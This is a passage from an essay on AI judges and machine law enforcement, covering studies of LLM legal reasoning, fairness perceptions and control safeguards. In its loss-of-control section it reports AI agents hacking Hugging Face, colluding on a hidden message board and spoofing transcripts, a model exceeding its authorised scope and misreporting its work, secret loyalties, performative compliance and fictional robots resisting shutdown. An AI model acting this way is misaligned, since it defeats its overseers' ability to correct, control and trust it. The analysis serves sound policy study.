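Formalism means deciding by the letter of the law, regardless of sympathy or consequences. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o decides this way by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and published in 2016. The case was a simulated appeal based on a trial at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

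Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent bound them less. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy had no effect. Law students in the same experiment had decided similarly to GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

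Their second experiment compared GPT-5 with 61 judges on a choice-of-law question, which asks which state's law governs a dispute. Some versions of the case called for a fixed rule and others for a flexible standard. GPT-5 reportedly gave the legally correct answer in 100 percent of cases and the judges in 52 percent, about the same as a coin toss between two states' laws. The judges did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but chance could explain that difference.

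In their paper on GPT-4o, Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately made the model a better judge or a worse one, and say the answer may depend on old disputes about what law is. Posner was blunter in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that law students are formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also suggested that the models behave this way because they learn from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of legal rules, whatever their actual reasons.

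The argument from experience is weaker than it sounds. Judges have decades of experience that students lack, but the experiment doesn't show that it taught them to use sympathy well. The choice-of-law results suggest otherwise, since judges got a technical question wrong half the time, which is hard to attribute to wisdom.

Sympathy also differs from equity. The ambulance in the park deserves an exception because of the rule's purpose, even if its driver is unpleasant. A sympathetic description in the file doesn't make a war-crimes defendant less guilty. A judge who responds to it may be showing ordinary partiality, at least where the only question is whether the conviction should stand. Ignoring the description would then be a strength of GPT-4o, though the first experiment doesn't show whether the model would also have fined the ambulance.

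LLMs also aren't formalists in every setting. In the Chinese sentencing tests by Hu and colleagues, the defendant's wealth and other legally irrelevant details changed the sentences that many models gave. GPT-4o disregarded sympathy in one appeal, but that isn't enough for a court to count on a model to disregard such details.

### Do LLMs respond to a rule's purpose?

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether LLMs look beyond a rule's words. Across five experiments with 13 models, they described simple rules together with the reason for each. One restaurant, for example, bans dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. Four people then arrive:

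| Who comes in | Breaks the words? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A man with a friend, for lunch | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o, rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person broke the rule. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected the answers of people and every model. Violating the wording moved the models' ratings by about 2.6 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose moved them by about 1.7 to 3.2.

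Earlier studies had published some of these stories, so the models might have memorised the answers. To check, the researchers wrote new stories that appeared after the models' training had ended. People gave the words slightly less weight on the new stories than on the old ones, which nobody had predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction, which is hard to explain by memory alone. In a later experiment with newer, cheaper models, the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the scale, and the models' ratings still correlated strongly with people's, with a median of about 0.91.

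GPT-4o was tested in both this study and the war-crimes appeal. It disregarded sympathy in the appeal but responded to purpose in this study, which supports treating sympathy and purpose separately. The complaint that a machine "cannot leave its program" therefore fits hand-coded programs much better than LLMs.

But a model can respond to a rule's purpose and still not make an exception. In an experiment with yes-or-no answers about people who broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, Claude 3 Opus answered that they had broken the rule in 89 percent of cases when told to answer quickly, and in 98 percent when told to reflect first. The figures for Gemini Pro 1.5 were 54 and 70 percent.

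The stories were also easier to interpret than most law because they stated the rule's purpose outright, whereas judges often disagree about what a statute is for. The models had to say only whether someone broke the rule. A person might well say that the man with the service dog broke it and still seat him, so the study measured how the models interpret rules but not whether they would show mercy.

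There is no single human standard for a model to match, either. "Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism" presents an international team's study of how more than 5,000 people in 15 countries weigh a law's text against its purpose (Georgetown Law, *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?*, 2023). If legal training makes people stick more closely to the text, a model that does the same may be behaving like an expert.

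### The dilemma

A machine enforcer or judge that can't depart from the rules will sometimes be unjust. But if its designers let it depart from them, the public has to trust its judgment, and its supporters can no longer say that it only applies the law. MacIntosh's argument faced the same difficulty.

Legal scholars draw a similar contrast between "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretion in the individual case, and "codified justice", which applies standard procedures routinely. An article by Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, reviewed in Jotwell, draws this distinction and argues that new technology can change what people value in law. People who grow used to fast, uniform decisions may stop missing equitable justice. That would make the dilemma less uncomfortable, but the hospital driver would still be penalized.

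A government could estimate the numbers that determine how bad each option is. Suppose that 10,000 drivers break a speed limit and 100 of them deserve an exemption. A rule-bound machine unjustly fines all 100. A machine with discretion exempts 90 of them but also exempts 2 percent of the other 9,900 drivers, which is 198 people. It prevents 90 unjust fines but grants 198 undeserved exemptions, so it does better if one unjust fine is worse than 2.2 undeserved exemptions, as most people would probably agree.

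But if the machine accepts stories about injured children, more drivers will tell them, and it might then excuse 10 percent of the undeserving drivers, or 990 people. Discretion would then be worthwhile only if an unjust fine is worse than 11 undeserved exemptions. An LLM that reads drivers' letters is also less consistent and easier to tamper with than a plain speed camera, so discretion removes some of the advantages that made machine enforcement attractive.

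Legislators can soften the choice by writing foreseeable exceptions into the rule, so that a driver who uploads a hospital record for that evening pays nothing. This keeps the machine simple, but it helps only people whose trouble somebody foresaw. Researchers can also measure how well a model avoids both rigid rule application and discretion without any legal basis. *JusticeAxis* (2026) places a model's judgments in criminal cases between these two extremes and scores them against three reference answers that lawyers wrote. It found that models of different sizes failed in different ways, and it describes its system as decision support, not as a court.

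A legislature could also let the machine depart from a rule only in the accused person's favour. The machine could cancel a fine but never punish someone for an act that the rule's wording allows, so the exhausted lorry driver would go free until someone amended the rule. A bad exception would then cost the state some money, but no driver would lose her licence because of it. This seems the most promising arrangement for minor offences in which the state is the only other party. It wouldn't work in a dispute between two citizens, where every favour to one side harms the other. It also wouldn't be safe for violent crime, because the victim may have to go home to the man the machine excused.

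## Loss of control over machine enforcers

A legislature that lets a machine excuse drivers can end the arrangement if it works badly, provided that the machine and the people who run it comply with the decision. Control is lost when the public and its institutions can no longer correct, overrule or stop the enforcers. This may happen because a ruler or faction captures the machines, because the machines act against their instructions, or because people depend on them so heavily that nobody is left who could take the work back.

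### Two fictional police forces

In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien named Klaatu lands in Washington with a huge robot, Gort. He explains that the other planets created a race of robots to patrol space and destroy aggressors. In matters of aggression, the robots have absolute power over everyone, including their makers, and "this power cannot be revoked." Earth may run its own affairs, but if it threatens other planets, the robots will burn it to a cinder.

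*Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still Part I* (Kozlovic, 2013) quotes the speech and collects critics' reactions to it. John Brosnan thought that placing basic human rights in the custody of a machine smacked of totalitarianism. Kozlovic answers that Klaatu and Gort are benevolent and that the planets chose this system deliberately. But the people who chose it have also bound their descendants, and Klaatu's good intentions don't help if he can't change the robots' orders.

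The film is a useful thought experiment because its robot police have only one problem, which is that nobody can correct them. Nobody has captured them, they do what their makers intended, and nearly everyone shares their purpose. But if they mistook a rocket meant to deflect an asteroid for an attack, Klaatu's people couldn't stop them. Yet the robots keep the peace because a planet that wants a war can't call them off.

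The plot is less strict than the speech because it includes an override. Klaatu teaches a woman a phrase that stops Gort from destroying the Earth, and an aggressor who learned it might be able to use it too.

In Robert Sheckley's short story *Watchbird* (1953), flying machines detect murders before they happen and stop the attacker with an electric shock. "You can't bribe them or drug them," an engineer says. Their program defines murder as violence that breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of a living organism. Some murderers don't show the usual signs, so watchbirds that can't learn would prevent only an estimated 70 percent of murders. The makers add learning circuits, which let the machines discover new forms of murder and share what they find with each other.

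At first, violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then the watchbirds knock out a slaughterhouse worker, prevent an execution and drive a surgeon away from his patient, who dies. Soon they are protecting flies, cars and the soil. The government orders a shutdown, but the machines have no central switch, and engineers can turn each one off only when it comes in for its weekly check. After the first few are switched off, the others conclude that watchbirds are living organisms and that switching one off is murder, so they stop coming in.

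They also count far more murders than before because they have widened the definition. They take the increase as proof that mild shocks don't work, so they begin to kill. Patrols in the predictive-policing model of Ensign and colleagues made the same mistake when they treated the results of their own activity as evidence about crime.

No one in Sheckley's story is corrupt, and the machines never rebel. They pursue the purpose they were built for, but their makers assumed they would understand "murder" as people do. That mistake now looks dated, since LLMs respond to a rule's purpose as well as its words and would hardly confuse surgery with murder. The watchbirds also act on each new definition before anyone has reviewed it, and stopping them requires their cooperation, which are both still relevant problems. The government could have settled for preventing 70 percent of murders and left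 the rest to detectives. Instead it sends up stronger machines, the Hawks, to hunt the watchbirds, and leaves out any restricting circuits to save time. The story ends with a Hawk discovering that there are other living things to kill.

### Capture and the officers who may refuse

A ruler needs police officers and soldiers to arrest thousands of opponents, and they may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal doesn't always stop a ruler. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government imprisoned him and used other commanders.

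As with bribery, the number of independent decision-makers affects whether an unlawful order succeeds. Suppose the order succeeds only if at least 800 of 1,000 officers carry it out, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing. About 700 will obey, so the order will almost certainly fail. If one system with the same chance of refusing replaces them, the order will succeed 70 percent of the time. But if the chance of refusing is only 10 percent, about 900 officers will obey and the order will almost certainly succeed, whereas a single system would still block it 10 percent of the time. Real officers also watch each other, so a few refusals can spread through a unit, or stop if the first refusers go to prison.

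*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check altogether. Even dictators have needed other people to fight, administer and work for them. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group could seize power without persuading many others to help. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly have military or police systems built to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Tests might miss this loyalty, and the systems might pass it on when they help build their successors. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than their opponents.

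The risk depends on how much of the refusers' work machines can do. In 2026 they can't do most of it. Officers remotely controlled the police robots in the Dallas shooting and the San Francisco policy, so an officer could still refuse to press the button. A new ruler would also need the cooperation of tax collectors, judges and power-station workers, who could strike. But a coup doesn't require machines to replace every soldier. A few loyal battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, and a few battalions of machines under the plotters' control might be enough too.

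A person who seizes power this way may lose it to the AI. A comment on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that he would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so a disloyal system could very easily take power for itself. Capture could therefore lead to the second form of loss of control, in which the machines act against their instructions.

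#### Face recognition and unrest in China

Machines can also strengthen a ruler by making his human officers more effective, and there is evidence for this. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese authorities buy face-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology works. TerraDaily reports that the study drew on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

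*Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarises research finding that public security agencies bought more face-recognition AI after local unrest, and that unrest in their area then declined. That decline alone proves little, because protests usually die down anyway and governments respond to them in many other ways. The researchers therefore also looked at good weather, which brings people onto the streets, and found that it led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

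The data on unrest come from a database of news reports, so some places may have become better at keeping protests out of the news rather than at preventing them. The cameras in the study identified people, but officers still decided whom to question or arrest. On the scale of delegation, the machines were only advising, so a ruler can apparently gain a good deal of control from machines that have no power to decide.

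Beraja and colleagues also found that the contracts helped the AI companies innovate, so the government's demand for control improved the technology it was buying. The effect may reach other countries. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to import it from China after unrest at home. These imports coincide with a broader decline in the quality of their institutions. The imports may not have caused the decline, since a government that is already dismantling its courts has good reason to buy surveillance AI.

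### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Machines might obey orders that human officers would have refused, and an obvious remedy is to build machines that refuse too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, an agent should be loyal to the people it works for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders, above all those that violate core parts of constitutional or criminal law.

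O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that a government should verify that AI agents will refuse to break the law before giving them any power, and that the test should include direct instructions to do so. AI models don't refuse automatically. In die-roll experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, LLMs complied with fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did.

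A machine that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger check than human officers. A ruler can threaten an officer's family or promote someone more obedient, but every copy of the machine would refuse him. Whether a machine would refuse reliably is uncertain. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the proposal to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and points out that comparable entities already exist in law. But she doubts the technology, because an agent may obey the law while people are testing it and stop when oversight weakens, which she calls "performative compliance".

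#### Who decides what is unlawful?

Suppose the interior minister orders police robots to arrest forty members of parliament for treason on the night before a vote of no confidence. He has a warrant signed by a judge, and the charge could be true. The robots have to decide within hours whether this is law enforcement or a coup.

The lawmakers could give machine enforcers a list of forbidden acts. In a discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay on the idea, its author says he means compliance with a defined set of human-made rules and doesn't argue that AI should follow every law. A short list is fairly easy to test. It could forbid machines to detain a member of parliament without the consent of parliament's presiding officer, even with a warrant. But a ruler can also read the list, and he will look for something it omits, such as closing the roads to the parliament building,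 citing a gas leak.

The robots could instead wait until a court approved the order. This is safer than leaving the decision to the minister, but a ruler who has filled the court with his friends will still get approval. And if the order responds to a real threat, such as an armed group about to attack, people may die while the robots wait.

An LLM inside the robots could also judge each order and recognise the gas leak as a pretext, which no list would do. However, LLMs are least consistent on hard legal questions, and the limits of emergency powers are among the hardest. The company that trained the model, or whoever writes its instructions, would also gain much influence over when a government may use force. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to report a consensus, and O'Keefe and colleagues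 call their own account only a first step.

All three answers are limited because a ruler with a majority in parliament can change the law, and a law-following machine will then enforce the new one. If demonstrating without a permit is a crime and nobody grants permits, the machine will lawfully arrest peaceful demonstrators. Human officers who have refused such orders usually did so out of conscience, not because of a legal opinion. Law-following machines would therefore protect people much better against a coup than against an elected government that removes their rights by statute.

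Mistaken refusals are also dangerous, but how dangerous depends on what the machine does next. If it does nothing more, human officers can carry out the lawful order it misjudged. But if it arrests the minister for giving the order, it has begun to govern. A machine enforcer should probably be able to refuse an order but not to resist the people who gave it.

### When machines act against their instructions

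In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and 700 joined the attack, according to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

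In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

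Both faults would be serious in a police force. A machine enforcer's authority is defined mostly by its limits. Officers may, for example, search one flat but not the one next door, or hold a man for a day but not a week. A robot that exceeded its orders to find evidence it would otherwise miss would break the law it was supposed to enforce. If it then misreported the search, a court that relied on its report wouldn't find out.

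The Hugging Face incident also weakens the case for relying on logs or on several AI systems to check each other. Such checks work only if the systems don't cooperate against the people who run them. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so a police force would need logs that the machines can't write or alter.

But neither case shows that machine enforcers would try to take power. METR's investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scoring software worked. The agents were also being tested on hacking, a very different task from patrolling a street. A police force couldn't use the figure of 700 out of 1,200 as a failure rate for planning, because the agents influenced each other and were all part of one incident. A speed camera with hand-coded rules can't do anything of this kind because it can't form a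 plan.

At least one agent judged the activity to be malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. This is mildly encouraging for those who want machines that refuse, and it shows that similar agents don't always make the same choice. But the attack went ahead anyway, because the other agents evidently didn't need the one that refused, whereas the commanders in Moscow needed their KGB officers.

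OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had found the problem. The check worked in that case, but the company both ran it and decided what to do about the result. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations that could establish whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training had caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such work could take weeks or months and would require deep access. One reader of the METR report objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms for the investigators and wanted them to have access like that of the American agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary. A state that buys machine enforcers can write such access into the contract, so that a robot that injures someone is investigated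 at least as thoroughly as an officer who does.

### Slow dependence

People can also lose control without a coup or a disobedient machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to give them something in return. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to listen to citizens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. No single step looks like a loss of control, because each replaces something slow and expensive with something better.

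The paper relates this to earlier work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who described a gradual handover of control that happens because institutions compete and automated ones are faster. It also cites Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning makes it easier to get what we can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. A city can measure police response times and recorded crime, for example, so its machines will improve them. But it may not notice if people stop feeling free to attend a demonstration, because that is hard to measure.

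Normal staff turnover could leave a city unable to return to human policing. Suppose a city has 1,000 police officers, 5 percent leave each year, and machines take over their work. After ten years about 600 officers remain, and after twenty about 360. If the city then wants to restore its old force and can train 100 recruits a year, it will need more than six years even if nobody else leaves. It may also have closed its training school before deciding to rebuild, and the remaining officers may have spent years supervising screens. Judges could lose their skills in a similar way.

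A growing volume of work can make an institution dependent on machines faster than the retirement of its staff does. The Australian agency that ran Robodebt would have needed roughly fifty times as many officials to match the scheme's fastest pace by hand. It could have done fewer reviews instead, since most of the new ones should never have happened. A court that used a machine to decide ten times as many disputes would find it harder to return to its old caseload, because those disputes would be real.

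*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. The criticism is fair, because people who lose their jobs and influence may vote for a ban while they still can, and if institutions decay badly enough, there may be nobody to run the data centres. But twenty years with the machines it already has would be enough to make a police force dependent on them, even if AI stopped progressing.

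So far institutions have been able to take work back from machines, at least where the machines did little of it. Estonian courts could stop using payment orders for consumer credit because they still had judges to hear those claims. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings, although it needed about two more years to review the old ones. The police captain in Sheckley's story keeps a skeleton crew of homicide detectives in case the watchbirds don't work. When the watchbirds fail, he calls back the other detectives, who still know how to do the job because only a few weeks have passed.

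### Correctable or incorruptible

The remedies for these dangers conflict. A state would make machine enforcers hard to alter to protect them from a corrupt ruler, but easy to alter so that it could fix their mistakes. Anyone who can correct the system can also corrupt it, as the agency that ran Diella could have done. Klaatu's robots are at one extreme, since nobody can alter them even to fix an error, and a police force that the interior minister can reprogram from his desk is at the other.

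#### Divided keys

A state could require several people to approve any change. Suppose there are five keyholders, say a judge, the ombudsman, the interior minister, and one member of parliament each from the government and the opposition. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of approving an abusive change, and an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a correction that the system needs. The results depend on how many keys a change requires:

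| Keys required | Chance that an abusive change goes through | Chance that a needed correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 8 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

One person acting alone would have a 10 percent chance of each kind of failure. Requiring three of five keys reduces both chances to below 1 percent, rather than lowering one by raising the other. This works only if the keyholders decide independently. If one party appoints all five and they always vote alike, both chances return to 10 percent. A ruler who wants to control the police will therefore start with the appointments, as rulers have often done with courts.

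Stopping the machines should need fewer keys than changing them. If a stop took two keys out of five, a necessary stop would fail only 0.05 percent of the time, but an attempt to stop the machines wrongly would succeed about 8 percent of the time. Where the machines issue speeding fines, a wrongful stop costs the state a few days' revenue. But if machines are the only police in a city, a gang or a group of plotters might want to stop them, so the city would need human officers who could step in.

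Divided keys also don't help if the system ignores them, as the watchbirds ignored their built-in order to come back. The off switch has to work even if the machine doesn't respond to commands.

#### Courts

Courts already correct the police, and they have to hear both sides and give reasons, which a committee of keyholders might not do. But courts are slow, and Robodebt continued for more than two years after a tribunal member ruled against it.

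A court also needs someone to carry out its judgment. If it orders the interior minister to release forty members of parliament and he refuses, it normally relies on officials and police officers who will obey the court rather than him. When the police are machines under the minister's control, nobody may be left to do this. The court would need its own key to the machines, so that its order could reach them without passing through the ministry. In its ruling on Diella, Albania's Constitutional Court asked for a way to suspend a system whose data may have been manipulated, but someone still has to be able to carry out the suspension.

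The court must also be independent of the machines it supervises. If the machine judge and the machine enforcer run on the same model, a fault or a secret loyalty in that model could affect both.

#### Expiry dates

A legislature could give machine enforcers their powers for a fixed time, after which the machines stop working unless it votes to renew those powers. An error that nobody can correct would then last no longer than the term. Expiry also makes inaction safer, because somebody has to organise a majority to keep a power rather than to take it away.

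Without repairs, the watchbirds will wear out in six months to a year. One manufacturer, who had objected to the learning circuits before the machines went into service, proposes waiting until they do. The government refuses because farmers can't plough and people would starve first. A time limit on machine enforcers has to be shorter than the time a society can endure them at their worst. That might be several years for machines that issue speeding fines, but only days for robots that use force.

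Expiry dates protect little against capture, because a ruler with a safe majority can renew the powers every time. They protect even less against dependence, because a parliament with no other police will vote for renewal whatever it thinks of the machines, much as legislatures often extend "temporary" emergency powers.

The vote is a real choice only if people could do the machines' work. A city could test this by switching off its machine enforcers for one week a year and having human officers take over, and the courts could do the same with machine judges. The week would be expensive, and some offenders would take advantage of it. But the legislature would learn how many officers it needs to keep without waiting for an emergency shutdown.

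## The right to a human judge and the value of human review

Officials who can switch off a machine enforcer protect the public as a whole, but someone with her own case may also want a human to decide it. Some people think the state owes her a human judge even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Others want a human involved only to catch the machine's mistakes, so they would not object to a machine that made none.

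### What a human decision might offer

Suppose a driver contests a parking fine, saying a branch hid the sign. In another court, a woman is on trial for murdering her husband. She says he had beaten her for years, and that she killed him because she believed he was about to kill her.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) connects the wish for a hearing to the work of two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron holds that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a norm applies to them.

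The driver needs only a little of this. Someone or something has to look at her photograph of the branch, and a current LLM can probably do that. At the murder trial, the jury has to decide what the wife believed and feared. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, considers empathy one of a judge's most important qualities and says AI lacks it, according to Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But jurors may have no experience of violence either, and they can badly misunderstand the wife. If empathy matters only because it leads to correct verdicts, a machine that reached correct verdicts more often would be preferable.

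In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be people who could one day stand trial themselves. This reason for keeping human judges doesn't depend on their accuracy. It is a good reason to keep juries in murder trials, but keeping them could mean more wrongful convictions. If juries convicted 2 out of 100 innocent defendants and a machine would convict 1, keeping the jury would send one more innocent person to prison for every 100 innocent people tried. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who believes in an absolute right to a human judge has to accept the additional wrongful convictions, however many there are.

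The need for reasons is a weaker ground for insisting on a human judge. A photograph showing a readable sign is a good reason to uphold the parking fine, and it is just as good when a machine gives it, provided the machine really decided on that basis. Human juries in English and American murder trials give no reasons. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) that juries need not give them, as long as safeguards such as the judge's instructions allow the accused to understand the verdict. A strict right to reasons would therefore require changes to many human courts.

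People may also want someone to hold responsible. If a parking fine is wrong, the city can refund it, and the driver probably doesn't care which official was to blame. A wrongful murder conviction can take decades of a person's life that can't be given back, so it matters more that particular people made the decision and could have refused to convict.

However, human judges are less accountable for their decisions than one might expect. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a man sued a Nevada state judge, claiming she had let AI make the entire ruling in his case. He argued that such an order was not a judge's act and that she had lost the immunity that normally protects American judges from civil suits. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit because producing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work.

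Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that Navarro's ruling left open whether the state judge had used AI and whether the law or judicial ethics would allow her to. A litigant who suspects a judge of using AI can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. A party could also appeal a machine's ruling, but nobody can discipline a machine, so the law would have to name a person or an agency accountable for its rulings.

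*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the American law professor Aziz Huq, considers several grounds for such a right and finds them too weak to support a general one. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This seems right for parking fines but is less convincing for murder trials, where role reversal and responsibility still count in favour of a jury. The amount of money at stake is a poor guide to which cases in between need a human judge. A dispute over £600 in unpaid rent is small for the landlord, but the tenant may lose her home.

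### How fair people find machine judges

People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that seems unfair can do harm even if its decisions are correct. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia therefore tested how Americans react to machine judges. They told participants about a man who loses in one of three cases: he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail before a drug trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

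The researchers varied three things at random: whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could work out how much each factor had affected the decision. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent. Participants still rated the human proceedings as fairer.

A hearing raised the fairness ratings of both the human judge and the algorithm, although John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words. As a result, people could consider an algorithm that gave John a hearing as fair as a human judge who didn't. An understandable decision helped in a similar way. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

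In an exploratory analysis, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference for the human than doubts about whether the algorithm had understood John or let him have his say. If that is right, published evidence that a machine is accurate might remove much of that preference, and empathy matters less to the public than Lord Sumption supposes.

But the participants were reading about a stranger's case. Someone who has lost her own may feel differently, and Lord Sumption thinks people accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine (Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). The researchers also told participants that the algorithm could assess John's credibility and emotions at the hearing. Real systems do this badly, so a court that claimed this ability for its algorithm might gain trust it didn't deserve.

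Two of the later experiments in NJB's *Mitigating the judicial human-AI fairness gap*, with 7,651 participants in total, added a human who looks at an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. They also varied whether this human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. People again rated the pure machine court as less fair than the human one. Adding a human closed the gap completely, and a brief review worked as well as a thorough one.

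Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, warn of "human-washing", in which a court could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate by having someone sign its decisions. Public opinion may therefore not force courts to take review seriously. Black liberals were harder to reassure. For them, human involvement closed only part of the perceived fairness gap, perhaps because they had less confidence in human judges to begin with.

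*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a smaller online experiment with 264 people, in which participants rated the mixed procedure about as fair as the human one. But Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, cite a study of 1,800 people who clearly preferred judges relying on their own expertise alone. How people react to a judge with an AI assistant may depend on whether they compare her with a machine or with a judge who doesn't need an assistant.

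### What the law allows

Official bodies mostly insist on a human judge. In a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, linked the right to an independent and impartial tribunal with access to a human judge. In guidelines published in December 2025, UNESCO tells courts to use AI to support judges, not to replace them. Neither document binds governments. In India, the High Court of Kerala went further in July 2025 and barred judges in the district courts it supervises from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment.

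The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk. Its preamble says that final decision-making must remain a "human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation. The binding rules require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to alert those people to the danger of relying too much on the systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that assist judges.

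The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, although national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this requirement disproportionate.

EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. Police forces can make them only if a statute permits it and gives people a right to human intervention. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this restriction harder to evade by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a machine's verdicts would still count as automated decisions if a judge signed every one.

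Britain's senior judiciary says in a position statement that courts are adopting AI to support judges' decisions, not replace them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI*, 2026). The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales, told peers that AI was "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art" (Legal Cheek, *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions*, 2026). But summarising a file can involve judgment too. For example, leaving a husband's earlier violence out of the summary changes a murder case.

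### Low-value claims and consent

Several senior British judges are nevertheless open to machine judges for small disputes. One reason is that courts expect far more claims, because litigants now use AI to write claims that once required a lawyer. Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court judge, said in May 2026 that AI might suit low-value online consumer claims, but that how courts use AI is ultimately a democratic choice, not one for judges (Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system*).

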